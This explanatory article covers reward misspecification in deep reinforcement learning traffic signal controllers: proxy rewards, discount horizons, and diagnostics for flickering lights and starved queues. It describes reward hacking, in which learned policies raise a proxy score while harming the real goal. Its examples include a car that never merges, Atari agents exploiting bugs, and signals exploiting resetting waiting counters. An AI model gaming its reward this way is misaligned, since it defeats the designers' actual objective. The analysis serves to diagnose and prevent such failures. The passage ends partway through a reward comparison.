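# Reward misspecification in deep reinforcement learning controllers: proxy rewards, short horizons and unstable control

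## Controllers that learn from a reward, and the vocabulary of signal timing

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the number that a learning system maximises and the result its designers want. It arises in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error to operate something such as a traffic light, a drone or a robot's joints. The designers have a true objective, such as short and fair journeys, but they train the network on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with the objective.

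A proxy reward sometimes diverges from the goal it stands for. An early report of this is *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control* (Van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2016). *Distributed traffic light control at uncoupled intersections with real-world topology* (Schutera, Goby and colleagues, 2018) summarizes its findings: a signal that learned only from delay, or only from waiting time, ended with jammed lanes beside fast ones or with flickering lights, which change so often that they harm traffic. Both measures seem like reasonable proxies for a short journey. Understanding how they can fail requires knowing how such controllers learn and how changing the lights disrupts traffic.

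### The learning loop

At each step, a reinforcement learning controller receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the controller receives a single number, the reward. At a junction, the state might be the queue on every lane and the current green, and the action might be to keep that green or end it. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026), the controller of a simulated junction chooses every five seconds between green for north–south traffic and green for east–west.

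The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts it to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each further reward. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Mundane and colleagues set γ to 0.99, while Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) used 0.8 in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*. By the rough rule 1/(1−γ), these values give effective horizons of 100 and 5 decisions, respectively.

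Two families of algorithm do most of the work. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum to expect after taking action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it nudges the old estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the nudge. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used version that restrains how far each update moves the policy. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) applies it to a signal whose reward includes penalties for waiting time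 and queue length.

Both families maximise the reward that the designers wrote, and neither has any other access to the true objective. Switching from one to the other may help a controller that learns badly, but it does not correct a wrong reward.

### Phases, dead time and saturation flow

A phase is a set of traffic movements that get green together, for example straight-ahead traffic from north and south. Each phase is followed by a yellow light and then an all-red period in which the junction clears. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives their combined length as 3 to 6 seconds. The dead time of a change is this interval plus the moment the first drivers need to start moving after their light turns green. The minimum green is the shortest time a phase must stay green, and it gives pedestrians time to cross.

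Once a queue is moving, vehicles pass the stop line at a steady rate, the saturation flow. If the gap between successive vehicles is h seconds, that rate is 3600/h vehicles an hour. Wei and colleagues derive the junction's capacity from it:

capacity = (1 − N·L/C) × 3600/h

N is the number of phases in a cycle, L the dead time per phase and C the length of the cycle in seconds. The result is the hourly traffic the junction can serve, summed over the busiest lane of each phase. With two phases, 4 seconds of dead time for each and a gap of 2 seconds between vehicles, a 60-second cycle can serve 1,560 vehicles an hour and a 20-second cycle only 1,080. If demand lies between those figures, a queue forms under the 20-second cycle and never clears. However, average delay grows in proportion to the cycle length once the cycle is longer than demand requires.

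Simulated junctions can lose time at similar rates. In *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a tool for inspecting what signal controllers have learned, a change of phase turns every light red for the first 3 seconds of a 10-second interval. A controller that changed phase at every opportunity would lose 30% of its time, not counting the time drivers take to react.

### What a signal controller can measure

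Most rewards for signals come from five measurements, alone or in a weighted sum.

| Measure | What it counts | Typical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | q, vehicles standing on an incoming lane | −Σq over lanes |
| Waiting time | w, seconds a vehicle has stood still | −Σw over vehicles |
| Delay | d = 1 − v/vmax, a vehicle's shortfall from the permitted speed | −Σd over vehicles |
| Throughput | n, vehicles that cleared the junction since the last decision | n |
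| Pressure | p = queue upstream − queue downstream, for one movement | −Σ\|p\| over movements |

Studies define the same terms differently. Some count a vehicle as waiting when its speed is below 0.1 metres a second, others only if its position has not changed. Wei and colleagues also found two ways of measuring waiting time. Some studies measure it from when the vehicle last moved, while others accumulate it from the vehicle's entry into the network. Under the first measure, waiting time resets to zero when a vehicle creeps forward by one car length, so the reward improves even though the vehicle has barely advanced.

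Delay expressed as a speed ratio is an instantaneous measure, equal to 1 for a stationary vehicle and 0 for one at full speed. Summing it over time gives the seconds lost. Maske, Chu and Kalabić (2020), in *Control of traffic light timing using decentralized deep reinforcement learning*, prefer the ratio to queue length because it rises as traffic slows, before a queue has formed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) defines delay as actual minus free-flow travel time and approximates it with the "time loss" output of SUMO, the free traffic simulator used in much of this research.

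Pressure accounts for traffic both upstream and downstream of the junction. A long queue upstream adds less pressure if the road downstream is also full, since a green light would only move vehicles into another jam. *Expression might be enough* (2021) defines the pressure of a phase as the sum of the pressures of its movements. Max-pressure control, an older rule that involves no learning, gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

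### Why journey time is rarely the reward

Wei and colleagues call short travel time the ultimate objective of signal control but advise against using it as a reward. A vehicle's travel time is unknown until its trip ends, and by then several junctions have each made many decisions, any of which may have affected it. Travel time also depends on factors the signals do not control, such as the vehicle's speed on an open road. Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for instead using quantities that correlate with travel time.

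Average travel time can mislead even when it is used only to evaluate controllers. Of the six controllers that Mundane and colleagues compared, the one that learned from waiting time had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds. It also had the longest queues, about 80 vehicles, and let only 381 vehicles through, compared with 664 for the best controller. Its average was probably low because it covered only finished trips and left out vehicles still stuck in the queue.

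Under ideal conditions a proxy can match journey time exactly. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, proved this for queue length at a simplified junction. Count the standing vehicles each second: ten vehicles in the queue means ten vehicle-seconds of waiting. Add these up from the arrival of the first vehicle to the departure of the last, and the total W is all the waiting that anyone did. The average travel time of N vehicles is then

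T = W/N + l/μ

where l is the length of the road and μ the free-flow speed. The lights cannot change l/μ, so the policy that minimises the summed queue also minimises travel time.

The proof sets γ = 1, so a vehicle waiting ten minutes from now counts as much as one waiting now. It counts only time spent standing still as delay, leaving out time lost to slowing down and speeding up. It also considers a fixed set of vehicles passing through one junction until the last has left. Working controllers usually discount future rewards and often observe only the nearest lanes, and under those conditions the guarantee does not hold.

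### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort mismatches into three kinds, and traffic supplies an example of each.

A proxy reward may include the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions. A reward that gives acceleration too little weight will shorten commutes but increase emissions. Rewards for signal control contain many such weights. The reward in *MARLens* subtracts 1 for each queued vehicle and 2 for each change of phase, values that its designers chose by experiment, so a phase change is penalized as much as two vehicles queued for one step. The right ratio depends on the junction. Zheng and colleagues found that different weightings of waiting time and queue length gave very different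 travel times, and they knew of no principled way to choose among them.

A proxy may also capture the wrong concept. Pan and colleagues simulated a motorway junction where a higher average speed does not always mean shorter journeys. A car controlled by the learned policy waits on a slip road to join busy traffic. If it merges, many drivers brake. If it stops for good, the traffic flows freely and average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because the people in the stopped car never arrive. Some of the trained policies stopped the car.

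Finally, a proxy may measure the right thing over too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways rewards a controller for pushing congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues apply this idea of scope to time as well as space, so a reward that covers only the next few seconds of traffic is another example of the same problem.

### Misspecification, reward hacking and failure to learn

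A proxy reward is misspecified if it differs from the true objective, whether or not anyone has trained a policy on it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true objective. Misspecification does not always lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks, and the true objective suffered under five of the rewards. The other four did no visible damage, at least for the policies they trained.

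A controller may also behave badly because it has not learned to score well on its own reward. Maske and colleagues saw this in a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco. Their simplest reward, the negative of the average delay of vehicles near each junction, produced no steady improvement in a million training steps. They then penalised long delays more than proportionally, kept distant vehicles from dropping out of the sum, and capped the penalty at badly congested junctions. With all three changes, learning settled after about 500 simulated hours, and trips averaged 152 seconds, compared with 196 seconds under a simple rule that favours the busiest approach.

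Those changes show that the most direct description of the objective may be a poor reward to learn from. Jansen (2020), in *Reward Definitions in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control*, treats learnability and alignment with the final goal as separate requirements, and the two can conflict. The cap made learning easier in Monaco, but once a junction reaches it, that junction's part of the reward stops getting worse even if the jam keeps growing.

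An observer on the street can't tell why a traffic light flickers. One check is to score the flickering policy and a steady one on the proxy reward in the same simulator. If the steady policy scores higher, the learner has missed a better policy. If the flickering policy scores higher, the learner has succeeded on a reward that favours behaviour nobody wanted.

The fault may then lie in the reward, or in a simulator that does not reproduce the harm an action would cause on a real road. SUMO, for instance, removes vehicles that have been stuck for a long time and places them elsewhere, which does not happen in real traffic. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Urban Traffic Light Control* (2017) reports that van der Pol had to add a penalty for light settings that made such removals more likely.

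### Why a plant differs from a game

Deep reinforcement learning became well known through video games, where the score often defines success. Pan and colleagues, for example, used the game's own score as the true objective for the Atari game Riverraid. Reward misspecification can still occur in games. Pan and colleagues cite agents that circle endlessly in Bank Heist and Kangaroo to collect the same small reward, and some of their own Riverraid agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. But if the score is what the designers care about, an agent that gets a high score in a strange way has still succeeded.

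Engineers call the physical system that a controller operates a plant, and it has no official score. Its parts wear out with use, whether or not the reward includes a term for wear. Flickering signals also break up groups of moving vehicles, which Mundane and colleagues link to higher fuel use, more emissions and a greater risk of collision. A reward based only on queue length leaves out all of these effects.

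Some limits can be enforced outside the reward. In the Manchester junction that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues simulated, the learned policy only requests a phase, and a conventional signal controller grants the request subject to minimum green times and safe clearance times. They therefore saw no need to test rewards for avoiding accidents or frequent changes. These checks can block dangerous changes but do not ensure that the permitted ones are worthwhile.

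The reward can also leave out some travellers entirely. The Manchester study excluded pedestrians and did not use the pedestrian phase. This is common practice. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on networks of learning signals and found only two whose reward included pedestrians or other travellers outside vehicles. In the rest, the reward did not count time spent waiting at a crossing. Some drivers can also fare badly when the reward is an average or a sum. Schutera and colleagues outperformed conventional control at nearly all the junctions they modelled in Friedrichshafen, a town in southern Germany, but noticed that the improvement came with much longer delays for a few vehicles.

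## Why a short horizon can produce rapid switching or endless waiting

When a signal changes phase, nobody crosses the junction for several seconds, and then the waiting queue starts to move. Whether the change increases a controller's total reward depends on how far ahead that total extends, and on when the initial delay and the later benefit affect the reward.

An invented junction with two phases, north–south and east–west, makes this easy to calculate. Each phase releases one vehicle every 2 seconds while its queue is moving, and each change of phase adds 7 seconds of dead time. Su and Deng (2026) get that figure in *LightSim*, a traffic simulator, by adding 3 seconds of yellow, 2 of all-red and 2 for drivers to start moving. The calculations for this junction are illustrations, not measurements.

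### The horizon in seconds

The rule 1/(1−γ) gives the effective horizon in decisions. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, convert it to clock time by multiplying by the length of a decision, δt:

horizon in seconds ≈ δt/(1−γ)

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used γ = 0.8 for their Manchester controller, which extends a green by 0.6 seconds at a time. Its horizon of five decisions therefore covers 3 seconds. Mundane and colleagues chose γ = 0.99 and a decision every 5 seconds, which gives a horizon of 500 seconds, or several signal cycles.

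Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little. At γ = 0.8, the first five rewards carry 67% of the total weight and all later ones carry the remaining 33%. For a signal, the weight that remains after the dead time matters most. If every decision lasts 0.6 seconds, a reward 7 seconds away has 7% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 99% under the 500-second horizon.

An engineer who moves from 5-second to 1-second decisions to make a signal more responsive, but leaves γ at 0.99, accidentally shortens the horizon from 500 seconds to 100. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by fixing a discount factor per unit of clock time and raising it to the power δt, the time between decisions. They also multiply each reward by δt. In this example, γ would have to rise to 0.998 to keep the 500-second horizon.

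The 3-second figure for Manchester holds only while the controller is extending a green. When it requests the other phase, the signal runs through its clearance interval and the next minimum green before the controller decides again. That whole period counts as one decision step, so it discounts later rewards by only one factor of γ.

### How much traffic the junction can carry

If each phase has g seconds of moving traffic and then 7 seconds of dead time, traffic moves for g/(g + 7) of the time. Under Wei and colleagues' capacity formula, the junction can therefore carry 1,800 × g/(g + 7) vehicles an hour. The last column of the table assumes a total demand of 1,000 vehicles an hour, split evenly between the two roads.

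| Green per phase | Share of time serving traffic | Capacity (vehicles an hour) | Queue at a demand of 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 42% | 750 | grows by 250 an hour |
| 15 s | 68% | 1,227 | stays bounded |
| 30 s | 81% | 1,459 | stays bounded |
| 60 s | 90% | 1,612 | stays bounded |

Su and Deng give the same 42% for 5-second greens. In their simulator, the flow rises steadily during the 2 start-up seconds, so the loss is about 6 seconds rather than 7.

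The same formula gives the shortest green that can carry a given demand. If ρ is demand as a fraction of 1,800 vehicles an hour, queues stay bounded only if

g > 7ρ/(1−ρ)

The green must last about 9 seconds at 1,000 vehicles an hour, 35 seconds at 1,500 and 119 seconds at 1,700, and no green is long enough at 1,800. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling for Multi-Hop Networked Transportation Systems With Switch-Over Delay*, Hsieh, Liu and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this limit for networks of junctions. They show that some policy can keep the average queue finite for any demand inside a certain region, but no policy can do so for demand outside it.

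Even a fixed rule that involves no learning can fail well inside that region. The Max-Weight rule, a relative of max-pressure control, serves whichever compatible group of queues has the largest backlog. If switching takes no time, it can handle any demand that any other rule can handle. Hsieh, Hou and Liu (2017), in *Delay-Optimal Scheduling for Queueing Systems with Switching Overhead*, point out that it loses this property when switching takes time, because it may spend too much time switching. Two long queues of similar length are enough to cause this, because serving one leaves the other longer and the rule switches back.

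### When the benefit lies beyond the horizon

Suppose the north–south road has a green light and its queue has cleared, but *a* vehicles per second still arrive and cross without stopping. Vehicles are queued on the east–west road. The reward each second is minus the number of queued vehicles. A vehicle that crosses never rejoins the queue, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward also maximizes the discounted number of departures.

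If the light stays as it is, *a* vehicles leave every second. If it changes, none leave for 7 seconds, and after that at most 0.5 leave every second. Write γₛ for the discount factor per second. A change can pay only if

0.5 × γₛ⁷ > a

With γ = 0.8 and fixed decisions of 0.6 seconds, the left side is 0.037, or one vehicle every 27 seconds. If vehicles keep arriving on the north–south road more often than that, it is optimal to hold that green forever. With γ = 0.99 and 5-second decisions, the left side is 0.49, close to the rate at which vehicles leave a moving queue. Switching is then worthwhile for almost any north–south traffic, provided that the east–west queue is long enough.

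The inequality does not depend on the length of the east–west queue. Vehicles leave at the same rate after the same delay whether 5 or 500 are waiting, so a growing queue never makes switching worthwhile. The optimal policy for this reward and discount factor therefore keeps these vehicles waiting indefinitely, and further training would not change this.

Holding a green light on an empty road can be the right choice. Solms (2021), in *Solving the non-preemptive two queue polling model*, reviews research on a single server that divides its time between two queues, which is essentially the problem of a two-phase junction. According to a classic result from 1987, when moving between queues takes time, the best policy is to empty the current queue and then wait there until the other queue passes a threshold. In the example above, the short horizon has in effect raised that threshold to infinity,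 so the controller never switches.

Vehicles in a quiet lane can also wait a long time for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Hsieh, Hou and Liu note that a rule based on queue length tends to give every queue about the same average length. By Little's law, the average wait is the average length divided by the arrival rate. If two lanes each hold 5 vehicles on average, the average wait is 30 seconds in a lane with 600 arrivals an hour and 5 minutes in a lane with 60. Their alternative rule compares how long the vehicle at the front of each queue has waited, and in their simulations it was fairer without increasing overall delay.

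### When the cost comes late or not at all

Some simulators omit the dead time when a signal changes. Liu, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, penalise a signal by the sum of the squares of its two queues, so releasing a vehicle from a queue of 11 reduces the penalty by 21 points and releasing one from a queue of 10 reduces it by 19. Without dead time, and if the two roads are otherwise alike, the best policy under this reward always serves the longer queue. It therefore switches after nearly every vehicle, because neither the reward nor the simulated traffic penalises switching.

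Queueing theory has a well-known counterpart. When a server can move between queues at no cost and each waiting customer costs a fixed amount per minute, the best policy under standard assumptions is to serve the non-empty queue with the highest product of that cost and the service speed. Solms reports that this rule can make the server switch queues almost infinitely often.

Flickering can also be optimal when the dead time is real but its consequences build up slowly. In the table, 5-second greens at a demand of 1,000 vehicles an hour add 250 vehicles to the queue every hour, or about 0.2 vehicles in 3 seconds and 35 in 500 seconds. A 3-second horizon gives the later queue growth almost no weight, so even a small immediate gain in reward can justify a change.

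A short horizon therefore leads to one of two opposite failures, depending on the order of events. The controller waits endlessly if the dead time comes before the departures, and switches rapidly if the reward rises at once and the congestion comes later. Three common features of rewards influence which failure occurs.

### Rewards for a change in the queue

Many controllers learn from whether traffic has improved since the last decision. In *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, Genders and Razavi (2016) rewarded a signal for reducing cumulative delay between actions. They listed changes in delay and queue length as the most common rewards in earlier research. Such a reward seems to encourage a policy that repeatedly lets a queue build up and then collects a reward for clearing it.

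With discounting and decisions of equal length, this does not pay. Let qₜ be the total queue at decision t, and let the reward be the reduction qₜ − qₜ₊₁. In the discounted sum, each queue after the first appears once with weight γᵗ and once with weight −γᵗ⁻¹. Collecting the terms gives

Σₜ≥₀ γᵗ(qₜ − qₜ₊₁) = q₀ − (1−γ) Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ⁻¹qₜ

No policy can affect the starting queue q₀, and the remaining term is the ordinary discounted queue penalty multiplied by the constant 1−γ. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically. If controllers trained on them behave differently, the cause must be the learning process or decisions of unequal length.

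Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of T decisions add up to q₀ − q_T, so only the first and last queues count. A policy that leaves 40 vehicles standing for an hour and clears them in the last few minutes scores as well as one that never lets a queue form. If designers put γ inside the difference, the reward no longer distinguishes between policies, because qₜ − γqₜ₊₁ adds up to q₀ under every policy. This is a case of potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, but here there is no other reward for the bonus to supplement.

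The algebra holds for any measured quantity, but the choice of quantity matters. Suppose a reward is based on the total delay so far of all vehicles still at the junction. A vehicle that waits w seconds contributes 1, then 2, and so on up to w, for a total of about w²/2. Without discounting, one wait of 100 seconds adds the same penalty as a hundred waits of 10 seconds. This reward gives much more weight than a queue penalty does to drivers at risk of starvation.

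### Charging per decision when decisions differ in length

In the Manchester set-up, extending a green takes 0.6 seconds and changing phase takes far longer. Suppose a phase change at the invented junction takes 12 seconds, made up of 7 seconds of dead time and a 5-second minimum green. Suppose also that both roads have long queues, the reward is the number of vehicles that have crossed since the last decision, and γ is 0.8 per decision.

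Each extension releases 0.3 vehicles, so a policy that always extends collects a discounted return of 0.3/(1−0.8) = 1.5. Each change releases 2.5 vehicles, so a policy that changes at every opportunity collects 2.5/(1−0.8) = 12.5. Constant changing maximizes this return because no decision earns more than 2.5. However, it moves only 0.21 vehicles a second, while constant extension moves 0.5.

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues define one of their rewards this way, as throughput since the previous action. A controller trained at their junction would not necessarily switch rapidly, because the timings there are different and queues sometimes run empty. But the way the reward counts throughput can by itself favour rapid switching, even though the measure looks harmless.

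A queue reward can have a related fault. The Manchester version reads the queues once per decision, while the version based on lost time adds up every simulated step since the last action. If 20 vehicles stand for one minute, the Manchester version gives a total penalty of 2,000 to a controller that makes a hundred extensions and 100 to one that makes five phase changes, although the vehicles wait 1,200 vehicle-seconds in both cases. If training adds up rewards over a fixed hour with little discounting, a policy can improve its score by filling the hour with phase changes, because they take longer than extensions.

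Solms uses a framework that handles unequal intervals, the semi-Markov decision process. Applied to a signal, it charges for every second of a decision and discounts by the number of seconds that have passed. For a decision lasting τ seconds, the target for a Q-network becomes

−(q₁ + γₛq₂ + … + γₛ^(τ−1) q_τ) + γₛ^τ max Q(s′, a′)

where q₁ to q_τ are the queues in successive seconds. The same correction repairs the throughput example. Extending then beats constant changing at any discount factor, because vehicles leave at the full rate from the first second.

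### Waiting-time counters that reset

Counting by the clock does not help if the measurement itself is faulty, such as a waiting time that resets when a car creeps forward. SUMO's standard waiting time resets in this way, because its code counts only the seconds since the vehicle last moved faster than 0.1 metres a second.

A controller can exploit this by changing the lights often. With 5-second greens, a lane stands for 19 seconds between greens: 7 seconds of dead time, 5 seconds of green for the other road and another 7 seconds of dead time. If every car in the lane moves up during each green, each car's counter averages about 7.5 seconds over the whole cycle. With 30-second greens, the lane stands for 44 seconds and the average is about 13 seconds. Seventeen cars under the rapid cycle therefore produce a slightly lower total than ten cars under the slow one.

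The rapid cycle also has less capacity, so its growing queue eventually outweighs this advantage. At a demand of 1,000 vehicles an hour, the queue takes about 100 seconds to grow from 10 cars to 17. A short horizon gives little weight to anything after that.

SUMO also reports an accumulated waiting time, which does not reset when a car moves, so using it removes most of the incentive to make cars creep. But by default it covers only the last 100 seconds, according to the SUMO manual page *Command 0xa4*, and this weakens the protection against starvation. A car that has stood for ten minutes adds 100 to the total, the same as one that has stood for 100 seconds.

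A reply in the Eclipse mailing-list thread *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane* tells a user to keep separate records for vehicles that wait through more than one cycle. The manual also lists two measures that keep accumulating, total waiting time for the trip and time lost since departure. Papers that report only a reward based on "waiting time" don't specify which of these measures their controllers learned from.

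### Bang-bang control and the band where staying put is best

Engineers call rapid switching between extremes bang-bang control, and they have known since the 1950s that it is the best possible policy for some problems. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses this theory to explain why learned controllers often push their motors to the limits.

Their system has a state s and a control a, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, so the effect of the control is proportional to its size. The reward is r(s) − c(a), where c is the cost of using the control. A standard theorem, Pontryagin's maximum principle, implies that the best control at every moment maximises

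H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Here p measures how much a small change in each part of the state would add to the reward over the rest of the run.

If the reward doesn't penalize the control, a appears only in the term (p·g)a. This term is linear in a, so it is largest at one end of the interval from −1 to 1. The best control is therefore 1 when p·g is positive and −1 when it is negative, and a tiny change in p·g around zero flips the control from one extreme to the other.

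Adding a penalty on control changes this. Seyde and colleagues show that a penalty proportional to the size of the control, c = |a|, creates an "off" zone, where the best control is zero as long as p·g lies between −1 and 1. With a quadratic penalty, c = a², the best control is p·g/2 up to the control limits, so it varies smoothly with the state. A reward that omits effort and wear produces neither the off zone nor the smooth variation.

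When p·g stays at zero for some time, the theorem does not determine the control. An optimal bang-bang controller may then have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. In practice, the controller can switch at most once per decision step.

A junction without dead time has the same structure. If the signal could divide each instant of green between two identical roads in any proportion, the best plan under a squared queue penalty would serve only the longer queue until the queues were equal, then split the green evenly to keep them equal. A real signal gives green to one road at a time, so it can only approximate the even split by alternating as fast as the simulator allows.

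A fixed penalty for each change removes the incentive to switch rapidly. Let V₁ and V₂ be the best total rewards from serving north–south next and east–west next, before any penalty for changing, and let K be the penalty. Changing from north–south to east–west is worthwhile only when V₂ − V₁ > K, and changing back is worthwhile only when V₁ − V₂ > K. When the two values are within K of each other, the best action is to keep the current phase. Dead time has a similar effect, because each change on the invented junction loses enough time to serve 3.5 vehicles.

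This band appears in exact solutions of several related problems. Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity*, study a service facility with costs for waiting, running and switching. The best policy either keeps the facility on permanently or uses two thresholds, turning it on when N customers have gathered and off when the number falls to M. *Stability of Polling Systems for a Large Class of Markovian Switching Policies* (2025) describes a two-threshold rule for a server with several queues. The server leaves its current queue only once another queue is too long and its own is short enough.

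Hsieh, Hou and Liu repair Max-Weight in the same way. Their rule switches only when the new choice is better than the current one by a sufficient margin, and they prove that it can again serve any demand that some rule can serve. Liu and colleagues showed that deep reinforcement learning can find a threshold too. In a very small junction model with yellow lights and γ set to 0.99, their DQN reproduced the threshold policy that an exact method had found.

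A band that is too wide causes starvation again. If the reward subtracts 1 per queued vehicle at each decision, a single car that waits for ever lowers the discounted return by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.8 this is 5, and any switching penalty above that makes it optimal never to serve a lone car on a side road. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 100, so the right size for a switching penalty depends on the horizon.

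### Three causes of flickering and how to tell them apart

A light may flicker because flickering is the best policy for its reward, as in the throughput example. Or the reward may be reasonable, but the simulator may leave out the dead time that would make flickering lower the reward. The two actions may also have almost equal values, so that errors in the network's estimates determine which one the controller picks.

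Near-ties between actions become more common as the time between decisions gets shorter. Tallec and colleagues prove that, in systems that change smoothly, the effect of a single action on the long-run total shrinks in proportion to the length of the step. The estimation error may not shrink with it, and in their experiments standard deep Q-learning performed badly with very short steps. Suppose that, with a queue of 20, both actions have a value of about −2,000 and the better one is ahead by 5. An error of slightly more than 0.25% in either estimate can then reverse their order.

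Errors of this kind are frequent during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a DQN learning Atari games changes its preferred action in a large fraction of states within a few updates. They consider noisy updates the most likely cause. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how updating a network on a small batch of examples also shifts its outputs for states outside that batch. After training, the network no longer changes, but it keeps the errors from its last update. If similar traffic states have opposite preferred actions, the light flips as traffic moves between them.

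To separate the causes, an engineer can first check the proxy reward by scoring the flickering policy against fixed greens of, for example, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. The comparison must use the same reward, discount factor and decision lengths as the training did. If a steady policy scores clearly higher, that suggests a problem with the learner. If flickering scores higher, that suggests a problem with the reward or the simulator. Beating a few steady policies does not prove that flickering is optimal, but for a very small junction, an exact solution like the one Liu and colleagues computed can show whether it is.

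When flickering wins, the engineer can add realistic dead time to the simulator and score the same policies again. If a steady policy now wins, the simulator was missing that dead time, and the engineer can retrain the controller with it included. If flickering still wins, the reward is at fault, and repeating the comparison with a much longer horizon helps show why. If the steady policy wins over the longer horizon, the discount factor was too low. Otherwise, the problem is probably in how the reward is measured or added up, for example a counter that resets or a penalty applied per decision.

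To test whether near-ties cause the flickering, the engineer leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a margin, so that the light changes only when the estimated value of the other phase is higher by a set amount. If a small margin stops the flickering and the proxy reward stays the same or rises, the changes came from estimation error. If the proxy reward falls, the changes were increasing it. Training several networks from different random starting points is a useful cross-check, because noise should make them change the light at different times in the same traffic.

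The causes can also occur together. In a simulator without dead time, the immediate queue penalty is the same whichever of two long queues has green, because both release vehicles at the same rate. Leaving out the dead time therefore creates an exact tie between keeping and changing the green, and estimation error determines every change. Adding the dead time removes the tie because each change now loses 3.5 vehicles' worth of service, so estimation errors smaller than that no longer make the light switch rapidly.

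## Experiments comparing rewards at simulated intersections

Researchers can study a reward's effect by training several controllers that differ only in their rewards and running them in the same simulated traffic. A controller may still score poorly because it failed to learn, not because of its reward. Most of these experiments measured delay but didn't count phase changes, so they are better evidence of which rewards shorten waits than of which cause flickering.

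### The 2016 report and the combined reward

The controller that Van der Pol and Oliehoek saw flicker used deep Q-learning. *Video Demo* (2016) contrasts this method with an older one that treats the traffic state as a linear combination of the states of individual vehicles. Schutera and colleagues summarize the findings without specifying which measure, delay or waiting time, led to flickering and which to jammed lanes.

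The way the two measures are calculated suggests that waiting time caused the flickering and delay caused the jammed lanes. A waiting-time counter that resets when a car creeps forward can favour rapid signal changes. Delay expressed as a speed ratio gives a stopped car the same penalty after ten seconds as after ten minutes, so a small queue on a side road never becomes more urgent. But a short horizon or errors in training could have produced either failure under either reward.

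Van der Pol and Oliehoek responded by combining the two measures and adding penalties for emergency stops, for changes of the lights and for teleportation, SUMO's removal of stuck vehicles. Schutera and colleagues adopted a version of this reward:

r = −0.1f − 0.1e − 0.4 Σdᵢ − 0.4 Σwᵢ

Here f is the penalty for flickering, e is the penalty for teleportation, and dᵢ and wᵢ are the average delay and average waiting time on lane i. The weights are based on earlier studies. If f is 1 for each change and w is in seconds, a change lowers the reward as much as an extra quarter of a second of average waiting on one lane. A penalty that small would mainly decide between actions that are otherwise nearly tied. It would matter much more if w ran from 0 to 1, as the delay ratio does, but the paper does not give the units.

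At all but one junction, the learned controller reduced mean time loss by at least five seconds compared with three conventional methods: a fixed timetable, a rule that extends a green while traffic keeps arriving, and a rule that extends it for delayed vehicles. The middle half of the vehicles had time losses within six seconds of one another. A few vehicles lost far more time, although most of these stayed within the range that conventional control produced.

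Traffic in this experiment was light. A vehicle entered with probability 0.2 at each simulation step, or about 720 an hour if a step lasts one second. The two-phase junction used for the earlier calculations can carry that much traffic even with 5-second greens, so rapid signal changes might have done little harm. Schutera and colleagues also did not train a controller without the flickering penalty or report how often the lights changed. Their results support the combined reward but do not show what the penalty contributed.

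Jansen, whose thesis Oliehoek supervised at Delft, tested several of the same reward terms. The rewards covered waiting time, delay, increases in vehicle speed, hard braking and changes of the lights. Combining waiting time with speed increases gave the best and most stable performance, measured by the average speed of all vehicles. That combination did not include the penalty for changing the lights.

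### Twelve rewards at a junction in Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They modelled a four-arm junction in SUMO and calibrated it with three and a half months of data from roadside vision sensors. The controller received only what such sensors could supply, namely how full each lane was and which phase was active over the last 12 seconds. It could give a green light to either the main road or the side roads.

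They trained ten DQNs for each of twelve rewards, starting with light traffic and moving to heavier traffic. They then tested each network 100 times at each of three demand levels. The low level was 1,714 vehicles an hour. The medium level, 2,117, was close to both the observed peak and the junction's capacity, and the high level, 2,400, was slightly above capacity. For each reward, they reported the best of the ten networks.

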